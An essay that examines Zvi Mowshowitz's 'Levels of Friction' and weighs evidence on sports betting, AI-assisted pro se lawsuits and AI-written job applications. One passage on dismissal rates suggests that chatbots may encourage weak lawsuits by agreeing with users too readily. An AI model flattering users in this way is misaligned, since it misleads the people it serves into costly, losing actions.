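# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Levels of Friction": what happens to institutions when AI makes costly actions cheap

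## The essay's argument

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Levels of Friction*, published on 10 February 2025, is an essay about friction, meaning anything that makes an action harder to take, whether effort, delay, expense, risk or social disapproval. Mowshowitz argues that many legal, social and economic systems work only because certain actions are a nuisance, and that artificial intelligence will force those systems to change by making the actions easier. He is a former professional trader, game designer and startup founder who, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, now fills much of his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, with long weekly updates on AI. He also posts on LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI.

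Mowshowitz starts from a LessWrong post, *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009), in which the blogger Scott Alexander observed that small obstacles deter people far more than their size would suggest. On a visit to China, Alexander got round the state's internet censorship from a café, using a free online proxy. Anyone who can follow instructions could do the same, but the censorship still works because few people bother unless they already distrust the government. Similarly, a shop can offer a $200 rebate on an $800 television and count on buyers not sending in the form. Alexander thought policy could use this effect by enrolling everyone in a pension and leaving those who object to do the paperwork to leave it. Mowshowitz infers that removing a small obstacle can release a great deal of the behaviour it prevented, which causes problems for whoever relied on it.

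### The seven levels

Mowshowitz puts actions on a scale from 0 to 6 and calls the steps levels or categories. In the table below, the examples for levels 4 to 6 are his, as are the betting app and the lawsuit, which he discusses later in the essay. The pension example is Alexander's, and the cocaine example is only an illustration.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Automatic, a default, required or heavily subsidised | A pension that workers join unless they opt out |
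| 1 | Legal, everywhere, advertised, with minimal friction | A bet by phone in a US state that allows it |
| 2 | Available and mostly safe, but annoying | Filing a lawsuit |
| 3 | Illegal or tricky, with some risk of legal trouble or lost status | Buying cocaine |
| 4 | Illegal, and the authorities will try to stop or ruin the offender | Murder |
| 5 | Governments will go to almost any length to stop it | Terrorism |
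| 6 | Physically impossible | Perpetual motion |

Mowshowitz assigns an action to a level based on how easy it is to do and what happens to people who try, not just on whether it is legal. Building a house or letting children play outside is nominally legal, but he thinks prohibitive conditions can push either to level 3 or even 4. A ban that nobody enforces leaves the forbidden act at about level 2. The level can also vary by person. Someone who refuses on principle to lie on a form faces a higher barrier than someone who doesn't mind, and he believes the medical system, for one, effectively forces patients to lie. Changes in laws, taxes, social norms, business models or the default settings of popular software can all move an action to a different level.

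The scale is rough because it combines how easy an action is, how heavily companies advertise it and how hard the state fights it. A drug can be illegal but easy to buy and unadvertised, and Mowshowitz gives no rule for placing such cases. This matters less than it might, because most of his argument concerns the border between levels 2 and 1, where the action is usually legal on both sides and the levels differ in how easy it is and how heavily companies advertise it.

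### Principles

Mowshowitz thinks friction is bad by default. Paperwork and dreaded phone calls waste time and leave useful things undone. He wants housing, power lines and drug development at level 1, but would keep the most dangerous AI models at level 2. The essay is about the exceptions, for which he offers some rules of thumb.

One suggestion is to watch relative friction, meaning how hard an action is compared with its alternatives. People drift towards whatever is easiest, so making the wrong thing slightly more annoying than the right thing changes what many of them do. Heavily regulating an orderly activity can also drive them to a disorderly rival. Music shows both effects. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Levels of Friction* recalls how Napster made it far easier to copy songs without paying; today YouTube and Spotify make copying unnecessary.

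Napster also illustrates another of his principles, that a change in the level of friction can change the nature of an activity. Copying an album for a friend and offering it to every internet user are more or less the same act in copyright law, but only the second threatens a record company.

Where friction has to exist, Mowshowitz wants it to destroy as little as possible, so he usually prefers taxes to tedium. Nobody gains the hour a caller spends on hold, but a tax that deters the caller just as much gives the money to someone else.

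Mowshowitz also expects trouble to come after a delay. When antisocial behaviour becomes easier, people take a while to notice and adjust, but then their habits change quickly and the new ones stick. This may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to test. If little happens in the first few years after friction falls, it could mean that the friction never mattered or that people have not yet adjusted.

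### Why some friction is load-bearing

Friction is load-bearing when a system depends on it, so that removing it changes how the system works. Mowshowitz gives five reasons why this happens. The most obvious is that the action is harmful, like theft, fraud or pollution. Other actions are harmless once but ruinous when someone repeats them without restraint. A shop can offer a generous returns policy, for example, only while few customers exploit it. Some actions, like writing a thank-you note by hand, convey something because they take effort. Friction can also limit demand where charging money would be unacceptable, as when the tedium of applying for a job holds down the number of applications an employer has to consider. Finally, friction on one option may balance friction on an alternative, so reducing only one makes people more likely to choose that option.

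These reasons overlap, and a job application falls under at least two of them. It still matters which reason applies, because the substitutes differ. A fee can replace tedium as a deterrent, but a fee attached to a thank-you note would not show how thoughtful the writer was.

Mowshowitz claims that current AI systems mostly move actions from level 2 to level 1, or make them so easy that they are in effect at level 0. An action is typically at level 2 because it requires a form, a long document, a phone call or a letter in the right register, and language models are good at those. He expects education to break down first, because effort was the point there, and he extends the claim to court filings, job applications and many commercial arrangements. Companies offer refunds, introductory interest rates and sign-up discounts on the assumption that claiming them takes more attention than most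 customers will give. A customer who uses software to claim all of them, perhaps with lies where those help, gets a deal that no company meant to offer.

The companies will have AI as well, and Mowshowitz grants that cheaper legal defence will offset some of the pressure from lawsuits, though far from all of it. The definition of friction implies a second limit, because AI mainly reduces effort. An action that sits at level 2 because it involves a filing fee, an in-person identity check or the awkwardness of suing a neighbour should stay there.

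### Sports gambling

The essay's main evidence that one step on the scale can matter comes from sports betting rather than AI. In 2018 the US Supreme Court struck down the federal law that had kept sports betting out of almost every state. Most states have since legalised it, and most of those allow bets by phone. Mowshowitz describes this as a move from level 2 to level 1, with billboards and advertising during games, and calls it a mistake. He does not want a ban, and would let people bet at physical locations. He would even leave alone those who take the trouble to get round the rules.

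States legalised sports betting at different times, and some permitted it in person before they permitted it online, so economists can compare the effects of each step. In *The Financial Consequences of Legalized Sports Gambling*, Hollenbeck, Larsen and Proserpio (2024) used credit records for about 7 million Americans. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in people's finances after a state legalised betting with the change over the same period in states that had not yet done so or never did. The published version of the paper reports that the average credit score fell by 0.7 points where any sports betting became legal, and by about 12 points where states that already had in-person betting added online betting. Bankruptcies and overdue car loans also rose. The 12-point fall is the figure relevant to Mowshowitz's argument, because betting was already legal in those states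 and the change was that people no longer had to travel to do it.

The size of the harm is uncertain. In their 2024 draft, Hollenbeck and colleagues set up the online comparison differently and found a fall of 0.39 per cent, which is under 3 points on an average score of 715. Goss and Mangrum (2026), in *Sports Betting Across Borders*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found a fall of about 1 point in median scores. They also estimate that legalisation turned 3.1 per cent of the population into active bettors. If those bettors accounted for all of a 12-point average fall, they would have lost nearly 400 points each on average, on a scale that runs from 300 to 850. Either many more people bet, or non-bettors' scores fall too (Hollenbeck and colleagues suggest that banks grow wary of everyone in a betting state), or the 12-point estimate is too high.

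Goss and Mangrum's other results support the essay better. Spending at online sportsbooks rose about tenfold after legalisation. The share of people at least 90 days behind on some debt rose by 0.31 percentage points, from 10.71 per cent. If the new bettors account for all of that rise, their own rate rose by about 10 points, to roughly double the starting figure. Goss and Mangrum call this a rough calculation because it assumes that legalisation affected debt only through betting and that the new bettors were not already likely to fall behind.

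They also used distance as a measure of friction. Betting apps check the phone's location, so a resident of a state without legal betting can drive across the border to place a bet. In counties within 15 miles of a legal state, betting rose by about 15 per cent as much as it did in the legal counties. The effect shrank with distance and was close to nothing at 60 miles, as Mowshowitz would predict. The debt results fit less well. Delinquency in the nearby counties rose by 0.18 points, which was 58 per cent of the rise in legal counties, even though betting rose by only about 15 per cent as much. Perhaps the people who will drive to bet are those least able to stop, or something else was going wrong in those counties.

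Colorado has since put some of the friction back. According to KUNC's *Restrictions to sports gambling in Colorado are signed into law* (2026), bettors there may make no more than six deposits in 24 hours and may not pay by credit card, and operators may not send certain phone notifications. The card ban fits an experiment mentioned in Alexander's post, in which people bid twice as much in an auction when paying by card as when paying cash. But legislators dropped plans to ban television advertising and bets on individual players' statistics, in part because the state now depends on almost $44 million a year in betting tax. Mowshowitz had warned against moving harmful activities to level 1 for quick money, and in Colorado that money has made it hard to move betting back.

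### Replacing effort with a fee

Colorado's limits are replacement friction, a new obstacle or limit added on purpose after an old one has disappeared. Mowshowitz would often make the new obstacle a payment.

A thousand people each have a possible complaint against a company, and the value they place on making it is spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. Complaining takes $800 worth of effort, so only the 200 people who value it at more than $800 complain. Then AI cuts the effort to $100, and 900 people complain. Finally, the company or a regulator adds a $700 fee.

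| | Complaints | Average value to the maker | Effort lost | Money transferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $800 of effort | 200 | $900 | $160,000 | $0 |
| $100 of effort | 900 | $550 | $90,000 | $0 |
| $100 of effort and a $700 fee | 200 | $900 | $20,000 | $140,000 |

The same 200 people complain at the end as at the beginning, and each bears the same $800 cost, but $140,000 now goes to somebody instead of being spent on form-filling.

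Whether the fee is worthwhile depends on what a complaint costs to handle. Without the fee, 900 complaints are worth $495,000 to the people who make them and take $90,000 of effort, a gain of $405,000. With it, 200 complaints worth $180,000 take $20,000 of effort, a gain of $160,000 if the fee counts as income for whoever receives it. The fee therefore gives up $245,000 of benefit to prevent 700 complaints, which is worthwhile only if handling each one costs more than $350. The fee is ideal only if handling a complaint costs exactly $700. Restoring the old number of complaints has no merit in itself, because it was only a by-product of how tedious complaining used to be. The case for a fee is stronger if many of the new complaints are bogus refund claims, because then the complainant's gain is the company's loss.

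This argument measures what people want by what they would pay, and a LessWrong commenter objected to this. The commenter wrote that money is a useful kind of friction, but "it will always cause more friction for those who have less money." In a longer post, *Rethinking Friction*, the same writer says that where money is the only friction, "the poor have laws that the rich can ignore", and describes five expensive sports cars parked illegally at a beach, each with a ticket that evidently didn't matter to its owner.

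The objection is sound, and we can use the example to see how much it matters. Suppose that half of the thousand people cannot raise $700, and that serious complaints are equally common in both halves. Under the old system, 100 people from each half complained. With the fee, the 100 from the better-off half still complain, but the other 100 do not, though their grievances are just as serious. Requiring effort was never fair either. A parent with two jobs has less time to spend on hold than a pensioner, and a rich person can pay an assistant to do it. Removing friction doesn't reliably help the poor either. Baker, Balthrop and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling Away Stability*, found that online betting reduced household savings, and that the harm, including more card debt and more frequent overdrafts, fell mainly on households already short of money.

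A refundable deposit answers part of the objection. A complainant might put down $700 and get it back if the complaint proves justified. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of success then faces an expected cost of $70, and someone with a 10 per cent chance faces $630, so the deposit discourages weak complaints more than strong ones. But complainants must still have $700 available, and half the people in the example don't. The scheme also needs an impartial judge, and a company that keeps the forfeited deposits isn't impartial. The deposit also hardly reduces the number of complaints if most of them are good. If every complaint had a 90 per cent chance of success, 830 of the thousand people would still go ahead.

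Means-tested fees deal with the shortage of cash directly. A charge of one day's income might be $60 for one person and $700 for another. But the people the discount is for would have to do the paperwork to prove their income, and Alexander's rebate suggests that many of them wouldn't. AI could fill in the form for them, but it could just as easily fill in a false one, so someone would have to check. A public body that can look up incomes in tax records and set the fee automatically avoids most of this, but a shop can't look them up.

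*Rethinking Friction* prefers penalties in time, such as community service, and fines that rise with repetition: $20 for a first parking offence, $80 for the next and $320 after that, with the rate falling again over time. Community service inconveniences wealthy people too, but it wastes time, and avoiding that waste was the reason to use money instead. Rising charges look more promising against abuse at scale. A first complaint could be free and a fiftieth ruinously expensive, and hardly anyone with an ordinary grievance would notice, whatever their income. Colorado's cap on deposits works in a similar way without charging anyone. Both approaches need a reliable way to tell that fifty complaints come from one person, and neither does anything about 900 people who have one complaint each.

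## Lawsuits: cheaper filing and a fixed number of judges

Mowshowitz expects that if AI moved lawsuits from level 2 to level 1, many more suits would be worth bringing and threats to sue would become credible. Rules that nobody enforces now would start to matter. He thinks the courts might be overwhelmed, even with AI also helping defendants.

A hypothetical case shows how these predictions fit together. A tenant has a 10 per cent chance of winning $20,000 from a landlord for housing discrimination, so the claim is worth $2,000 on average. A lawyer would cost $5,000, so the tenant won't sue, and the landlord, who knows this, can ignore a threatening letter. If software drafts the complaint instead, the tenant pays only a $405 filing fee and spends a few evenings on the case, which makes the suit worth bringing. If defending it costs the landlord $10,000, any settlement below $12,000 saves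 the landlord money, although the claim is worth only $2,000. AI that cut the landlord's legal bill to $1,000 would lower that limit to $3,000, but the tenant would still have reason to sue.

AI makes a lawsuit easier to prepare. A plaintiff in a US federal court has to show that the court has jurisdiction, find the law that the defendant broke and set out enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. Language models help with all of this for almost nothing. They don't change the $405 federal fee, though a court can waive it for people who swear that they can't afford it. They also don't add judges, since only Congress can create federal judgeships, and it last did so on a large scale in 1990. The fee doesn't rise with the hours a judge spends on a case, so the difficulty of preparing a complaint was load-bearing friction that helped to ration those hours.

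### More people are suing without a lawyer

The best evidence concerns self-represented (pro se) litigants, who go to court without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since late 2004 and 46 million docket entries, the lines in a court's record that log each motion, order or hearing. They excluded suits by prisoners and mass litigation, such as thousands of claims over one defective product.

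For nearly two decades, about 11 per cent of these cases involved a self-represented litigant. The share was still 11.4 per cent in the fiscal year that ended in September 2023, but it rose to 14.5 per cent in 2024 and 16.8 per cent in 2025. The number of such cases, which had averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022, reached 41,490. The number of cases with lawyers did not fall, so most of the additional self-represented litigants probably would not have sued otherwise, although some may have gone without a lawyer while other people hired one. Almost all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs, whose number roughly doubled, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly.

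Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people had represented themselves before ChatGPT. The self-represented share rose sharply in the half of the caseload where this had been more common, which includes civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely changed in the other half, which includes patents, insurance and product liability. The work in the first half is more formulaic. The federal courts publish a standard complaint form for the types that make up about 63 per cent of its cases, and for none of the types in the second half. The method somewhat favours this result, because if self-representation rose by half in every type of case, a type that started at 50 per cent would gain 25 points and one that started at 4 per cent would gain only 2.

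Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found much the same rise in 2.8 million federal filings. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer averaged 11.3 per cent from late 2007 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and 16.9 per cent from then until September 2025. The trend was almost flat before the release and rose by about 3 percentage points a year afterwards, with no significant jump at the release itself, as one would expect if people took up a new tool gradually.

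Growth may have slowed since. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) counts 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If this is for the fiscal year, like the earlier counts, it implies a full-year total of 44,000 to 50,000, depending on whether it includes May.

State courts handle over 90 per cent of American civil cases, but the evidence there is thinner. According to Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*, civil filings rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mostly because of contract disputes, and court administrators don't know whether AI was responsible. AI seems unlikely to explain much of a rise that early, when the self-represented share in federal courts had not yet changed.

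### Whether AI is the cause

Shah and Levy call their study "necessarily descriptive". Everyone with an internet connection got access to ChatGPT at once, so no comparable group went without it.

They ran Pangram, a commercial AI detector, on 200 complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. The sample mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by people representing themselves, and has too few of the latter. Some accounts, including the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, wrongly give 18 per cent as the figure for self-represented complaints alone.

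Georgetown Law, in *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, disputes that AI is driving the increase. Filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT. Household debt grew to $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. In 2025 the Trump administration also cut back the agencies that sue on behalf of ordinary people. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, for example, lost an estimated 70 per cent of its lawyers. Georgetown Law adds that the self-represented share rose from 10 to 14 per cent between 2008 and 2012, when AI can't have been the reason.

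The early start is a weak objection. One of Shah and Levy's two databases, which gives higher shares throughout, shows an increase from 12.5 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 14.1 per cent in 2022. But the share was also 14.1 per cent in 2019, so the increase looks like a return to the level before the pandemic. By 2025 the share was 19.9 per cent.

Debt doesn't explain the federal figures well either. If more people were facing suits they couldn't afford to defend, the number of self-represented defendants should have risen, but it fell. Hard times could also leave plaintiffs unable to pay a lawyer, but Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented litigants with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent. Combined with the growth in filings, that suggests roughly three quarters of the additional plaintiffs had no waiver. The $405 fee evidently did not deter them, but the work of preparing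 a complaint may previously have done so.

Weaker federal enforcement is harder to rule out as a cause. It would lead more people to file civil rights and consumer suits, which are also where AI helps most, so we can't separate the two causes in 2025 by comparing case types. But weaker enforcement can't explain fiscal 2024, when the share had already risen by 3 points under the previous administration.

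Another explanation for the pattern across case types, from Georgetown Law, is that people who own patents or shares can afford lawyers. But the half of the caseload that barely changed also includes claims for Supplemental Security Income, a benefit for disabled and elderly people with little money. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share fell by 2.3 percentage points across all Social Security cases. The comparison isn't decisive, because lawyers in benefit cases often take their fee from the award, so clients need less cash to hire one. Still, the timing, the fee waivers and the case types together make AI more likely than debt to be the main cause, though nobody can say how much of the growth AI explains.

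The reliability of detectors matters less to that conclusion than Georgetown Law suggests when it warns that they often mistake human writing for AI, especially writing by people whose first language isn't English. Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints, almost all from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't account for the rise. The amount of AI text is much less certain. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026) reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same state-court complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings.

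The Stanford team calibrated its detectors with filings in which judges had found fictitious citations, since AI had almost certainly helped to write those. It then estimated how many new complaints were more like those filings than like filings from before ChatGPT. On this measure, the AI-assisted share of the complaints examined in Santa Clara rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the figure also covers San Francisco and excludes debt collection. The true share could be higher, because people who use AI carefully may write complaints that don't resemble those with invented citations.

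The most direct link between AI and new suits is in Vermont, where self-represented plaintiffs filed about 45 federal cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Shah and Levy traced nearly all the increase to immigrants who wanted a judge to order the government to decide their long-delayed applications. Online groups shared instructions for suing in Vermont, which has a small court with a fast docket. One widely read guide told applicants to have Microsoft Copilot write the petition and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. This is close to what Mowshowitz predicted, since applicants could already ask for such an order but few had. However, the instructions may have mattered as much as the AI, and Vermont accounts for only a small part of the national increase.

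### What the new suits achieve

Shah and Levy found little sign that the new suits did worse than earlier ones. One would expect worse results if people had previously avoided suing because their claims were weak. They compared self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, so that slow cases from recent years would not distort the result. Judges dismissed about 60 per cent before ChatGPT and 63 per cent afterwards. Settlements rose from 20 to 23 per cent, outright losses fell from 19 to 13 per cent, and wins stayed below 1 per cent.

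Cohen-Sasson looked instead at complaints that seemed to involve AI, judging by their vocabulary and the evenness of their sentences. These cited more law than other recent complaints by self-represented plaintiffs, but judges dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the rest. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 6.4 per cent of those that seemed to involve AI and 8.4 per cent of the others, but the first figure represents about three wins in 47 cases, too few to show much.

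The two studies are compatible. The flagged complaints made up about a sixth of those Cohen-Sasson compared, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher would raise the overall rate by only about 1.3 points. It is less clear why flagged complaints are dismissed more often. AI may encourage people to bring weak claims, partly by agreeing with them too readily. It may also write bad complaints for good claims, because federal judges want a plausible account of what happened and chatbots can supply citations more easily. Or the people who rely on AI may have had worse prospects anyway.

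Settlements are better evidence than wins for the prediction about credible threats. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. More defendants are therefore reaching agreements with opponents who have no lawyer, as the landlord in the example would. The records don't show how much the defendants paid, or whether they settled because the claim was good or because fighting it cost too much. The records also leave out disputes resolved by a letter alone. The prediction therefore has some support, but it is mostly indirect.

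### Whether AI can help defendants

*AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that better tools for defendants will restore the old balance. It distinguishes the outputs of legal work, such as briefs and motions, from the outcomes clients want. Success often depends on doing better than the other side, so if AI makes both sides more productive, each may have to produce more to get the same result. A party can also gain by making the dispute expensive for its opponent, who may then settle on worse terms.

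Curl and colleagues use discovery as a precedent. This is the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents easier to search but also led to far more of them, and lawyers could ask for too much or bury an opponent in irrelevant files. In a survey of very large US companies, average annual litigation costs in major cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is too limited to show that digitisation caused the increase.

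There are early signs of something similar now. Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases averaged 23.3 docket entries in their first 180 days by mid-2025, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Cases with lawyers on both sides rose from 18.2 to 22.5. The increase in both groups could mean that each side is responding to the other's filings, or just that everyone finds writing easier.

A motion that takes little effort to write can still be expensive to answer. Bloomberg Law's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) describes an Oklahoma case in which a worker suing his employer filed an AI-assisted motion that cited fictitious cases. The defence asked for $7,000, partly for the time it had spent on the motion, and the judge fined the worker $500.

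Mowshowitz is probably right that AI will only partly help defendants. The arms race does not cancel the gain for plaintiffs, because someone who could never have afforded to sue is better off with a laborious case than with no case.

### How the courts are coping

Curl and colleagues point out that people would still have to wait for a judge even if AI made all legal drafting free. Demand on the courts has grown. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented cases were producing 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Entries per case had risen by 38 per cent, and the number of cases by about 87 per cent in the courts they could measure. Some press accounts mistakenly give the 158 per cent as the increase per case.

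Self-represented cases filed from 2023 to 2025 were as likely to end within 180 days as those filed from 2015 to 2019, so the courts have not slowed down by this measure. One reason is that these cases are still a minority, and total civil filings in fiscal 2025 were only about 14 per cent above their earlier average. Judges disagree about the burden. ArentFox Schiff quotes Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, calling the surge "an existential threat to the federal courts". But *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026), a news article, reports that Judge Braswell and many colleagues find AI-assisted cases easier to rule on.

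If AI-written suits overwhelm the courts, the courts may still finish cases on time but decide more of them wrongly. Curl and colleagues describe what happened when technology made it cheap to buy old debts and sue over them. Debt collection suits in the United States grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, and more than 70 per cent of defendants lost by default because they never responded. Some overwhelmed state courts passed cases to assistants or relaxed their standards of evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 such judgments in Los Angeles and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any default judgment and another 10 per cent awarded too much money.

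So far judges have mostly responded by punishing mistakes. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) cites a tally of more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts sanctioned people over AI errors, including an order for an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700. The New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era* reports that several federal judges make self-represented litigants disclose their use of AI and certify their citations, and that some courts ban it. These rules add back useful friction by making people check their work. But they do little to limit the number of suits, and they will matter less as models stop inventing cases.

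Other orders are meant to reduce the number of filings. In November 2026 a Florida appeal court told its clerk to reject one man's filings unless a lawyer signed them, as Hill (2026) reports in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*. The man, a disbarred lawyer, had filed more than 70 documents in a lower court since April 2025. Like a charge that rises with each complaint, such an order stops a persistent offender without affecting anyone else. But it would not stop most of the growth, because Cohen-Sasson found that 79 per cent of the apparently AI-assisted complaints came from people who had not appeared in the data before. A higher filing fee would affect those people too, but it would be hardest on the poor.

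The alternative is to increase what courts can handle. Shah and Levy suggest sending simple cases to magistrate judges or a special fast track, and Curl and colleagues favour more judges. AI could also help existing staff. Worledge and colleagues had 66 law students check default judgments with and without an AI assistant that pointed to the relevant passages. On the checks that required the most searching, the assistant cut errors by up to 62 per cent and time by up to 34 per cent. A 34 per cent time saving would let the same staff do about 50 per cent more checks, whereas the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel, whom Curl and colleagues cite, expects AI to increase litigation two- to fivefold.

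## Job applications and coursework: effort as evidence

The work of applying for a job limited how many people applied, just as the work of preparing a lawsuit limited how many people sued, but it also gave employers evidence about who was suitable. Mowshowitz writes that applying used to be so annoying that most people applied for far fewer jobs than they should have, so an employer could advertise a job and consider whoever applied. He says AI-assisted applications have ended this in software, where anyone who uses a public portal "will get nowhere" and only applications made through channels with some new friction count. He expects other industries to follow.

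Employers may receive more applications than they can read, and AI could help with that. But if the applications no longer help employers choose, reading all of them wouldn't solve the problem.

### How effort becomes evidence

In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained that an act can be evidence of a quality if people who lack that quality would find the act too difficult or expensive. Such an act is called a costly signal. Spence's example was education. A degree can persuade an employer that a graduate is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people would have found it too hard to finish.

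Cover letters can work in the same way. Suppose an interview is worth $100 to any applicant, and a letter tailored to the job costs a well-suited applicant $40 of effort and a poorly suited one $150. Only the well-suited applicant gains by writing one, so the employer can interview everyone who sends a tailored letter. If AI cuts the cost to $2 for both, both will write, and the letter will no longer help the employer tell them apart.

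But applicants can't easily stop writing tailored letters. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are well suited and the employer has time for 20 interviews. Before AI, all 20 interviews went to suitable people. Now all 100 applicants send tailored letters, and an employer who picks at random will interview four suitable people on average. As long as the employer ignores applications without a letter, a $2 letter gives each applicant a one-in-five chance of an interview, worth $20, so everyone writes one.

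A $40 application fee would not fix this. The letter was informative because of the gap between $40 and $150, whereas everyone would pay the same fee. The fee would reduce the number of applicants, but the poorly suited would have no particular reason to drop out first unless they expected to fail the interview, which would make it worth less to them.

### Evidence from an online labour market

Two studies test the theory on Freelancer.com, where people compete for short remote jobs by submitting a price and a brief written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, based mostly on signs that the writer had read the job post and responded to it.

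Before ChatGPT, proposals worked much as Spence's theory predicts. The same worker scored higher on proposals that took longer, and the time spent predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Workers spent less than a minute and a half on the average proposal, so even a little effort was informative. Employers valued a one-standard-deviation improvement in tailoring as much as a $25.67 reduction in the bid, when the average bid was about $150.

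By 2024 that value had fallen to $14.85. Scores had risen but no longer predicted five-star results. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. The time a worker spent still predicted good work, but employers had no way to see it. Employers still put some value on tailoring, possibly because proposals kept a little information or because employers were slow to stop trusting them.

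Cui, Dias and Ye's *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025, revised November 2026) studied the launch of that AI tool in April 2023. The tool wrote a proposal with one click, but only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use it, and employers couldn't tell who had. The study measured tailoring by how much a proposal's wording overlapped with the job post, and compared workers with and without access before and after the launch. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. The workers who had tailored least gained most, which narrowed the gap between workers that had made tailoring informative to employers.

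Across 5.8 million bids, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private conversations that an employer starts with an applicant) weakened by 52 per cent after the launch. It weakened by about 70 per cent for proposals written with the tool, but also by 36 per cent for those written without it, so people who still wrote their own letters got less credit for tailoring them. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22 per cent. The tool may not account for the whole change. GPT-4 had come out only a month before it, and this part of the study compares the whole market before and after the launch, with no unaffected group.

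The finding that employers hired less able workers comes from a simulation, not from the evidence above. Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals, so that employers chose by price and visible characteristics such as reputation. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19 per cent less often and workers from the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Wages fell by 5 per cent, which roughly compensated employers for the loss of ability.

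The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far, since real employers in 2024 still learned something from proposals. It also depends on effort having been a sign of ability, because a worker's ability is estimated partly from the effort that went into the proposal. The observed outcomes are milder, and Cui and colleagues found no change in hiring, job completion or wages in the months after the launch. In Galdin and Silbert's longer data, employers filled jobs at 97 per cent of the earlier rate, and the completion rate barely changed. But a less able worker may still finish the job, so these measures could miss a decline in quality.

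Freelancer.com is itself a public portal for software work, and employers there hire almost as often as before, so Mowshowitz's claim is too strong for this market. But applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so each one is less than half as likely to win. Portals for permanent jobs may have suffered more, because most don't show employers reviews from past clients.

### How many applications employers receive

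In Britain, the Institute of Student Employers (ISE) has surveyed graduate recruiters since 1991. *The application explosion*, by its head of insights (Tyler, 2026), reports an average of 140 applications per graduate vacancy, up from 38 two decades ago. *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up* (Brooks, 2026) gives 86 for 2023 and 141 for 2026. HRreview's *Graduate job applications hit record high* reports that the 2024 survey found 140, so almost all of that increase came in a single year. Digital and IT jobs were among the most competitive in 2024, with 205 applications per vacancy.

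Job applications have also increased in the United States. Walker (2026), in *The job application got faster. The job search got worse*, cites data from the recruiting firm Ashby showing that applications per hire rose from roughly 100 in early 2021 to about 291. Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, reports a much smaller increase since before the pandemic in the number of applications job seekers send. The measures differ because applications per hire also rise when companies hire fewer people, and Burleigh notes that US hiring is close to a ten-year low.

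AI is therefore only one cause. Most of the British rise from 38 to 86 must have come before students could use ChatGPT. Tyler also blames a shortage of jobs, employers who have dropped minimum grade requirements, and candidates who apply first and decide later whether they want the job. ISE adds LinkedIn's Easy Apply button, which reduced friction without generating any text. These causes fit Mowshowitz's general theory about friction better than his specific claim about AI.

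### What employers use instead

In the ISE's 2025 survey, 79 per cent of employers were redesigning or reviewing their recruitment as students made more use of AI. Many of the replacements for current methods rely on things that AI can't produce in a minute, and each gives some applicants an advantage.

Referrals are informative because an employee who recommends a bad candidate loses credibility, but referrals favour people who know someone at the company. Relying on work history favours established workers over newcomers. Tyler warns that stricter academic filters can undermine efforts to recruit from a wider range of backgrounds. Closing vacancies early favours people who have an application ready, and AI makes it easier to prepare one in time.

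Live interviews and supervised tests come closer to measuring the work itself. Tyler reports that some employers are holding live interviews earlier because candidates use AI to script answers to recorded ones. In-person tests favour people who can travel and take time off, and they require too much staff time for an employer to offer them to 140 applicants.

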